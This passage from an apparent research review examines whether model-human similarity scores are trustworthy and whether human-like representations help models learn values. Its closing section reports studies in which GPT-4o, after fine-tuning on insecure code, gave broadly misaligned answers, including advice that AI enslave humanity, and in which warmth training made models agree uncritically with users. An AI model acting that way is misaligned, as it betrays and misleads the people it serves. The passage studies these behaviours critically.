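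Finally, a system can add the vector only when the prompt resembles the kind it is meant for. In tests by Siu and colleagues, this conditional steering gave most targets a better balance between intended effects and side effects than applying the same vectors everywhere. It worked poorly for social bias because the relevant prompts were too similar to ordinary ones, so the system often added the vector when it shouldn't have. Conditional steering also keeps benefits from carrying over to other tasks. A size vector added only for triplet questions can't make the model more human-like elsewhere, though it can't do much harm there either.

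## Can a model score as human-like without becoming so?

Yes, and with some scores this happens easily. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) turned random numbers into data that scored close to 1 for similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains, but the data still lacked some of the information about the monkeys' task in the real recordings. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) made a vision model's mistakes more human-like by blurring the test pictures, without changing the model. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that steering has made a model more human-like, unless other kinds of test agree.

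### Turning noise into brain-like data

Cloos and colleagues used electrode recordings from five experiments on nonhuman primates. In two of them, monkeys watched moving coloured dots, and a cue told them whether to report the colour or the direction of movement. Each set of recordings is a table *X*, with a row for each moment or trial and columns for the activity of the neurons. The procedure had four steps:

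1. They filled a table *Y* of the same size with random numbers.
2. They computed the similarity between *Y* and *X* under one chosen measure.
3. They adjusted every number in *Y* slightly in the direction that raised the score, and repeated this until the score was close to 1.
4. Along the way, they trained a simple classifier to read a fact about the task from *Y*, such as whether the cue was for colour or movement.

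The last step is a decoding test. If the classifier does as well on *Y* as on the real recordings, *Y* contains that fact in an equally accessible form.

The score at which this happened depended on both the measure and the experiment. In one of the two experiments with dots, the score at which the synthetic data came close to the real recordings in the decoding test ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across measures. With angular Procrustes, a relative of the Procrustes fit, a score of about 0.5 was enough for one experiment with dots, but the other required about 0.8.

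Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and ordinary linear regression did worst. In the second experiment with dots, even data that scored near 1 on either measure never reached the decoding accuracy of the real recordings. Regression could also fail when Cloos and colleagues penalised large weights and scored it on held-out conditions, depending on the strength of the penalty.

Ordinary regression can also score well by chance when nobody checks it on held-out data. The recordings from the second experiment have 462 rows and, after some compression, 278 columns. Regressing them on 278 columns of pure noise would explain about 278/461, or 60%, of their variance.

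### Why a few directions dominate

Like representational similarity analysis, CKA compares two tables of pairwise similarities, here between the rows of *X* and between the rows of *Y*. If *K* and *L* are the tables, and each entry is the product of two rows summed over the columns (after subtracting each column's mean), then

CKA = Σ *K*<sub>ij</sub>*L*<sub>ij</sub> / √(Σ *K*<sub>ij</sub>² × Σ *L*<sub>ij</sub>²).

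This is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. It is 1 when the tables are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

Neural activity usually varies a lot along a few directions and only a little along the others. Cloos and colleagues worked out what happens to the score when noise replaces the activity along one direction and everything else stays the same. If λ<sub>i</sub> is the variance along direction *i*, and noise replaces direction *k*, then approximately

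CKA = (sum of λ<sub>i</sub>² without direction *k*) / (sum of all λ<sub>i</sub>²).

CKA squares the variances, so directions with little variance barely affect it. The Procrustes measures depend instead on *q*, the unsquared share of variance that remains. Here, the Procrustes fit used for the maps of size and kind equals *q*², and the angular version equals 1 − (2/π) arccos *q*.

Suppose that the recordings vary along only two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, and that the cue affects only the second. Replacing that direction with noise removes everything the recordings reveal about the cue, but the scores are:

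| Variances | CKA | Linear regression | Procrustes fit | Angular Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The CKA of 0.99 in the first row looks like an almost perfect match. The angular Procrustes score of 0.71 is the clearest warning, but someone who didn't know what score to expect might still consider it respectable.

The optimisation showed the same pattern. *Y* first came to match the direction of largest variance, and under CKA it matched directions with less variance only at very high scores. When Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variances, *Y* matched the directions at nearly the same scores as before. The score therefore captures high-variance directions first, whether or not they relate to the task.

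The directions that make a model score as human-like need not be the ones along which its representations vary most. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, looked for the directions in language models that best predict the brain activity of people listening to natural speech. A small set was enough, but it took many more of the highest-variance directions to predict brain activity equally well.

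These results show that steering could remove information without lowering the score, as the naive transform did when it matched human choices but made CLIP worse at learning new classes. They don't show that steered models lack information, because a steered model starts as a trained network rather than noise. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation method may also affect the order in which *Y* acquires information.

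### Human-like by which measure?

Cloos and colleagues tested whether different scores measure the same thing by optimising two at once and seeing which combinations were possible. On the one dataset they used, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse. CKA and two common versions of representational similarity analysis were mostly independent, so a high score on one guaranteed little about the other.

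Similar disagreements occur with real models. Cloos and colleagues trained networks on the two tasks with dots and compared them with the recordings. The measures ranked the networks differently and disagreed on whether the networks were closer to the recordings than a crude baseline was. That baseline was the neural activity averaged over all conditions, so it contained no information about the cue.

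Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, compared a much wider range of scores. They used Brain-Score, a public collection of tests that compare vision models with the brains and behaviour of people and other primates. Across 80 models and 69 scores, the average correlation between scores was only 0.198. The two models with the best overall results ranked 71st and 75th on the tests that used brain recordings.

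Ahlert and colleagues' result for odd-one-out choices is especially relevant to steering. In 42 models, agreement with people on these choices correlated more with similarity to V1, an early visual area of the brain, than with scores on other behavioural tests or similarity to later visual areas. This is surprising, because picking the odd one out of a cat, a dog and a candelabra seems to depend on what the objects are. Some of the low correlations may reflect noisy scores rather than separate kinds of human-likeness, and the paper's conclusion assumes that the scores are sound. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that steering a model on odd-one-out choices will raise its other scores.

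The choice of measure also changes what human-likeness seems to be good for. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* compares three kinds of alignment in six vision models. One is alignment of visual strategies, which measures whether a model relies on the same parts of a picture that people attend to. The other two are agreement on coarse and on fine similarity. These are the rank correlations between each kind of alignment and how well people could predict where a model's features would be active:

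| Kind of alignment | Human data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Visual strategies | Attended parts of pictures | 0.14 |
| Coarse similarity | THINGS | 0.84 |
| Coarse similarity | Levels | 0.71 |
| Fine similarity | Levels | 0.20 |
| Fine similarity | NIGHTS | −0.41 |

A researcher who used only THINGS would conclude that human-like models are easier to understand, but one who used only NIGHTS might suspect the opposite. With six models, only the THINGS correlation was statistically significant, so the differences between rows are suggestive at best. Even so, researchers who claim that "alignment" helps with something should say which kind they mean.

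### A better score from blurred pictures

Wolff and colleagues studied a benchmark that asks whether models make the same mistakes as people. Participants saw distorted pictures for a fifth of a second and sorted them into 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle. The main score, error consistency, compares how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

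κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a model and a person are each right on 80% of pictures, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. κ is then 0.28 if they agree on 77% of pictures and 0.375 if they agree on 80%, so a difference of three pictures in a hundred changes κ noticeably.

A second score, shape bias, uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among the pictures for which the model names one of the two objects, it is the share where the model chooses the shape. People nearly always choose the shape.

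The previous best model on error consistency was Imagen, which generates pictures and can also classify them. Earlier researchers had suggested that learning to generate pictures made it more human-like. But Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Wolff and colleagues tested whether this step could explain the result by taking a version of CLIP that doesn't generate pictures, freezing its weights and removing detail from the test pictures only:

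| | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| CLIP, shrunken pictures | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |

Blurring closed more than half of the gap between CLIP's original error consistency and the average between two people. It also helped almost all the other models in the study. So the generative training may have contributed little to Imagen's score.

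Wolff and colleagues also used an algorithm to learn the best filter for CLIP, which raised error consistency to 0.38. That filter had 12,544 adjustable numbers, and they fitted and scored it on the same set of fewer than 12,000 pictures. They limited overfitting by forcing the filter to be smooth, but 0.38 is still weak evidence of how the filter would do on new pictures. The simple blur is more convincing because it has only one adjustable number, its strength.

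The network's weights stayed the same, so any given set of pixels still produces the same activations. If the researchers remove the filter, the gain disappears.

The improvement may still be partly real, because the human eye and early visual processing also lose fine detail, especially when a picture appears only briefly. Wolff and colleagues built a filter from earlier measurements of human sensitivity to contrast, without fitting it to the benchmark, and it raised error consistency to 0.365. If we count the filter as part of the model, the system has become more human-like in what it can see. But the filter doesn't change how CLIP organises objects, which is what steering toward human similarity judgments tries to change.

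The blur also reduced accuracy by six percentage points. Some loss may be unavoidable, because a model that never makes mistakes can't share any with people and so has an error consistency of 0. Wolff and colleagues did not test whether the filter brings CLIP closer to brain recordings. They say Brain-Score resizes pictures in a way that would interfere with the filter.

### Activations and answers in language models

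For language models, the verdict can depend on whether researchers look at the activations or the answers. *Cat, Rat, Meow* reports both for the same word triplets. The activations count as agreeing with people if the word most people chose is closer to the reference word by cosine similarity, and the answer counts if the model names that word when asked. These are the results for some instruction-tuned models:

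| Model | Agreement from activations | Agreement from answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 80% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 79% | 79% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 82% | 83% |

The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time. Judged by its activations, even the smallest model is almost as human-like as a person, but its answers are no better than guesses. The mismatch is more extreme in the four OpenELM models. Their activations agreed with people on 77% to 81% of triplets, but they almost never gave a valid answer.

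A low score based on a model's answers doesn't show that the model lacks human-like representations. When Studdiford and colleagues prompted Qwen-2.5 14B to judge by size, its answers fitted the human map poorly, but its activations might have fitted better. Conversely, training that improves a small model's answers may only teach it to use what it already represents. This is also a plausible explanation for the result of the word-rating experiment.

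The activation scores are somewhat inflated because they come from each model's best layer, which was chosen using the same triplets used for scoring. The best layer also varies between models. In one OpenELM model, agreement rose fairly steadily through the first two-thirds of the network, while in Gemma-2 2B it had two separate peaks. Comparing two models at one fixed layer could therefore favour either.

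Even in the best layers, how much closer one word was than the other only weakly predicted how divided people were (correlations below 0.4). For "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", but "rat" was closer in every model without instruction tuning. Both choices make sense, since a rat is an animal, like a cat, and a meow is the sound a cat makes.

The choice of neurons can matter even more than the choice of layer. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) looked for "expert" neurons, whose activity distinguishes sentences about a concept from other sentences. They measured the similarity of two concepts as the fraction of their combined experts that both concepts share. If "cat" has 100 experts, "dog" has 80, and they share 60, the similarity is 60/(100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5.

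On 1,000 word pairs, similarities computed from expert neurons correlated with human ratings at 0.79 in the largest of three Pythia models, close to the agreement between people (0.84). The usual measure, cosine similarity between final-layer activations for single words, correlated at no more than 0.25 in any of the three, so someone who used it would conclude that these models are barely human-like.

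The comparison is not entirely even, because the method found the experts using 400 sentences about each concept, whereas the usual method had only the word alone. Another language model wrote the sentences, and a sentence about cats may also mention dogs, so some of the shared experts may reflect which words that model tends to put together. The abstract of a later version of *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* reports that the method also does better than sentence embeddings, so context probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

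Some researchers call a pattern in a model's answers a "representation", which can make the evidence sound more direct than it is. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had people and language models rate sentences on 40 questions, such as whether each was sarcastic. They compared the average ratings, then compared which sentences received similar patterns of ratings. Models generally resembled people less on the second comparison. For sarcastic sentences, one Llama model's correlation with people was 0.007. Both comparisons use ratings, so they show only that the models' answers differ from people's in their finer structure. Their conclusion that similar outputs may come from different underlying representations may be true, but these comparisons don't establish it.

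### When a score is good evidence

Similarity scores can still be useful. Cloos and colleagues recommend interpreting a score by checking how much task information and how many directions of variation the data must contain to reach it. An improvement from steering is convincing when it also appears on held-out items and under several measures, and when decoding tests show that the model has kept the information it had before.

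But the measures must be able to fail for different reasons. More sets of human judgments did not reveal the damage from the naive transform, but a decoding test did. Learning new classes from five examples is a decoding test, since the classifier has to predict the class from the frozen representation.

The vision models provide the best evidence by this standard. CLIP with gLocal and the AligNet models agreed with people more on new items and new measures, and on average they also learned new classes better from few examples. Meeting the standard shows that these models became more human-like without losing much of what the tests measured, but not that human-likeness caused the practical gains, as AligNet's control without human choices illustrates.

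The brain-tuned speech models come close to a case where a model became more human-like, since both their alignment on new material and their accuracy on phonemes improved. But alignment was always measured with a form of regression, and a different measure might not have improved. Centaur improved on a broad range of tests, but habits in people's key presses may explain part of its success.

The experiments that steered language models toward size or kind, or trained them on word ratings, don't settle this question, because they measured alignment only from the models' answers and included no decoding test. An easy test would be to decode size and kind from the activations before and after steering, to see whether the models had lost information about either one.

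## Do human-like representations help a model learn human values?

Human-like representations can help a simple agent learn which actions people approve of, provided the representations cover those actions. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) found that agents whose similarities between actions more closely matched people's were better at applying people's moral ratings to new actions. But the agents were rewarded for following those ratings, so the experiments show how well an agent can learn people's values, not whether it would adopt them. They also don't show that steering a large model on similarity between objects would help it learn those values.

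### Shared concepts and shared values

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system has to share people's concepts before it can share their values. It gives the example of a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one with the same amount in it. The child and an adult may both want to divide the juice fairly but disagree about what is fair because the child lacks the concept of volume.

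Familiar words can hide a similar mismatch in an AI system. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that had learned to label pictures with snow in the background as "wolf". They also warn that human-like representations don't guarantee that a model uses the corresponding concepts as people do.

An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), makes the argument more precise using inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone act and infers what they want. In the paper's example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she buys her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will wrongly conclude that she prefers fast food.

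A better observer considers what Alice wants, *R*, together with where she thinks she can walk, *T*:

*P*(*R*, *T* | path) ∝ *P*(path | *R*, *T*) × *P*(*R*, *T*).

Suppose she is equally likely at first to prefer the bakery or the restaurant, and equally likely to know or not know about the building. Her trip to the restaurant rules out only one of the four combinations, that she prefers the bakery and knows how to reach it, which leaves a one-in-three chance that she prefers the bakery. If she later chooses a bakery on an open street over a nearby restaurant, the better observer can conclude that she preferred bakeries all along. The first observer has to treat one of the two trips as a mistake.

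Rane and colleagues tested both kinds of observer on simulated walkers in mazes. In the hardest case, a walker who overlooked the openings reached their preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The observer that assumed full knowledge confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the other inferred the right one. Of 100 human participants, 70% also got it right, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. The instructions had already explained that some walkers overlook the openings, so participants didn't have to think of this themselves.

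The better observer knew about the openings and the walker didn't, so their concepts differed. The observer succeeded by working out which concepts the walker was using. Steering a model toward average human similarity judgments may not teach this skill, because the model would also have to represent how one person's understanding differs from another's.

Understanding what someone wants is also different from wanting them to have it. A con artist may know exactly what a victim loves and fears, and understanding the victim better makes the fraud more effective. The maze experiment can't test for this difference, because its observers only draw conclusions about the walkers and never act on them. Wynn and colleagues describe representational alignment as helpful but not sufficient for value alignment.

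### How an agent learned moral ratings

Wynn and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Pay for a nice cup of coffee at the local cafe." Twenty people rated the morality of each action from 0 to 100. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were, giving more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. The main experiment had four steps:

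1. The researchers gave an agent a fixed table of similarities between the actions.
2. On each of 1,000 turns, the agent chose one of 10 actions, drawn at random from a set of 25.
3. It received the average human rating of that action, plus a little noise, as its reward. It then updated its predictions of the ratings but couldn't change the table.
4. Finally, it chose among the other 25 actions without any further learning.

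The table matters because the agent expects similar actions to have similar ratings. Suppose it has learned the scores of two actions, *y*₁ and *y*₂, on a scale where negative numbers are immoral. If the two have similarity *p* to each other and a new action has similarity *g* to both, the predicted score of the new action is

*g*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *p*).

If the old actions scored −2 and −1 and *p* is 0.5, an agent with a *g* of 0.6 predicts a score of −1.2 for the new action. An agent with a *g* of 0.1, which represents the new action as having little similarity to the old ones, predicts −0.2 and is more likely to try it. As in the theory of few-shot learning, a learner whose representations differ from its teacher's learns less from each piece of feedback.

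### Three ways to vary alignment

In the first set of experiments, Wynn and colleagues built the similarity table from invented moral scores. They made the table less accurate by replacing the scores of up to 50 actions with random ones. Over more than 2,300 runs, agents with more accurate tables learned faster, earned more reward and chose fewer immoral actions. The correlation between alignment and the number of immoral actions was between −0.70 and −0.80, depending on the type of agent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two actions are similar in an accurate table exactly when their moral scores are similar, so the table already contains much of what the agent has to learn.

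In these simulations, agents that learned about each action separately, without a table, did better than agents with very inaccurate tables. So an agent can learn which familiar actions people approve of without human-like similarities, but without any similarities it has no basis for judging new ones.

The second set used real human ratings and took the tables from 20 language models. The correlation between a model's similarities and people's ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the most human-like table matched people's similarities rather poorly.

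Third, Wynn and colleagues gradually mixed each model's table with the human one. They report that this improved every model's performance on every measure. This is the closest of the three to steering, because it changes one agent's alignment instead of comparing different agents. But mixing in the table of a much stronger language model might also have helped, and they didn't test this.

### Better judgment of new actions, but not always safer learning

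The 20 language-model tables gave the most detailed results. Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with people's ratings of nine other qualities, including compassion and honesty. The table below shows how strongly alignment correlated with an agent's average reward and with how often the agent chose "bad" actions (those with a human rating below 50).

| Rating to learn | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions among new ones |
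|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Alignment helped most with new actions. For morality, human-like similarities between new and familiar actions mattered most. Alignment on those pairs correlated at 0.77 with reward on new actions, compared with 0.50 for pairs of familiar actions. This fits the theory's prediction that errors in *g* usually do more harm than errors in *p*.

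The evidence for safer learning is more mixed. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, agents with more human-like tables chose slightly more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that the extra bad actions had ratings just below 50, and that these agents chose far fewer of the worst actions. That would fit with their higher average reward, but it means that the claim of safer learning depends on the rating below which an action counts as bad.

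Difficulty is the clearest exception, because more human-like tables made agents worse at judging new actions. Wynn and colleagues suggest that people's abilities differ too much for a shared similarity structure to help. They call the difficulty result not statistically significant, although they treat weaker correlations in the same experiment as significant. They probably counted repeated runs with the same table as independent, since a correlation of 0.13 across only 20 tables couldn't be significant. The strong results on new actions are more convincing than the weak ones during learning.

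A control experiment showed that the content of the table matters. When Wynn and colleagues based the similarities on the lengths of the descriptions, agents chose immoral actions on 594 of the 1,000 learning turns, compared with 38 when they used the human table. When the reward was the length of the description instead, agents did better during learning with the length table than with the human one.

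### Would steering on objects help?

The researchers chose the agents' goal. If they had reversed the sign of every score, the formula above would have reversed the sign of every prediction, and the errors would have been the same size. A human-like table would therefore be just as useful to an agent rewarded for doing what people condemn. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use such methods to teach an agent harmful values.

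The similarity judgments were also closely related to the task. People comparing stealing a quarter with refusing to pay a taxi driver probably notice that both are dishonest, so their answers already contain moral information. There is very little in a judgment about objects, such as that a lemon is more like a lime than a tennis ball. Steering a model with object judgments might help indirectly if it corrected a mistake such as confusing a toy gun with a real one, but this experiment gives no reason to expect better moral judgment in general.

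Large language models may also have little left to gain on such a simple task. Wynn and colleagues asked nine chat models to choose actions, showing them the rewards from earlier choices. Most models averaged less than one immoral action during learning. The correlation between alignment and average reward was only 0.1, so alignment accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward. They suspect that training on human preferences had already taught the models to do well, so a harder test might show a stronger relationship.

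Finally, changing a table of 50 actions is much simpler than changing a neural network. The agent's table affects only its predictions of ratings, but fine-tuning a language model can change how it answers questions about anything.

### Training on one value changes others

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how training a language model on one value affects other values. It used 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. The values include admitting uncertainty, giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone.

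The researchers trained four open models with between 7 and 32 billion weights, using two methods. One used 5,000 example answers that followed a value, and the other used 4,000 pairs in which one answer followed the value better than the other. The main analysis covers the 49 values with enough data for both methods and uses a separately trained copy of each model for each value.

To test the copies, Liu and colleagues wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. In one, a gardener with no time for research demands a simple yes or no about pruning roses before a frost, so a confident answer may hide real uncertainty. If training changes a model's score on some value from *a* to *a*′, the effect is

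(*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) for a rise, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* for a fall.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 counts as 0.25 because it closes a quarter of the remaining gap, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.45 counts as −0.25.

Training moved the target value by 0.26 to 0.42 on average, depending on the model and method, but other values moved too. In one version of Qwen-3 8B, the target moved by 0.33 and other values by an average of 0.18 in either direction. The largest fall was 0.79. Following one value in these scenarios usually means going against another, so a fall may mean only that the model now gives that value lower priority.

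The pattern of changes depended more on the training method than on the model. The effects correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 between models trained with the same method, but at only 0.58 to 0.69 between methods, even for the same model.

### Predicting which values move together

To predict these changes, Liu and colleagues represented each value by a direction in a model's activations. One method was difference-in-means, which takes the difference between the average activations for answers that support the value and for answers that oppose it. If two values have similar directions, training on one should promote the other.

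The best activation-based methods correlated at 0.45 with the measured effects, while comparing written descriptions of the values correlated at only 0.05. As with the side effects of activation steering, training on one value can affect a second value differently than training on the second affects the first, so no symmetric measure could score above about 0.89. Activations therefore help predict how training will spread, but not nearly well enough to replace testing.

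Liu and colleagues also used activations to sort 266 values from real conversations with Claude into four groups: attunement to people's emotional needs, rigor, stewardship of society's long-term welfare, and integrity. These groups show which values a model represents similarly, not which ones rose together in training. Still, training models on values that this method puts in the same group tended to have similar effects.

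The grouping matched the training results better than LitmusValues, an earlier scheme with 16 categories drawn from theories of human values. This hints that models may organise values differently from people, but the two schemes also differ in other ways, and Liu and colleagues didn't ask anyone how similar the values seemed. Their study supports the idea that a model's own similarity structure influences how training spreads, but doesn't test whether a more human-like structure would make the results safer.

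### When bad behaviour spreads

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained language models to write insecure code and found harmful behaviour unrelated to coding, which they call emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a press summary in Japanese, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time after this training. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others contained violent advice.

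What the model learned seems to depend on what the code implied about the model's own conduct. A referee notes in the published reviews of Betley's *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that the broad misalignment doesn't appear when the users in the training examples ask for insecure code. In that case, the model is helping the users by writing it rather than betraying them.

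It is still unclear how the behaviour spreads. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post, describes follow-up research in which general misalignment fitted the training data better than a narrow bad habit did. In that research, separate training runs also reached the same internal representation of general misalignment. If the post describes the research correctly, a model may behave badly in general because that is easier to learn than behaving badly only when it writes code.

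The effects of training on good behaviour can also carry over to other behaviour, with mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which models trained to be warmer made more errors and agreed uncritically with users more often. They also cite Jagadeesh and colleagues, who found that training on specific positive traits improved behaviour across a variety of tests.

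None of this shows that training on human similarity judgments would change a model's conduct. Deciding whether a softball is more like an apple or a golf ball doesn't involve helping or betraying anyone, so the results of training on insecure code are a poor basis for predicting what such training would do. But the experiments that steered language models to compare things by size or kind, or trained them on word ratings, didn't test conduct, so they can't rule out a change either.
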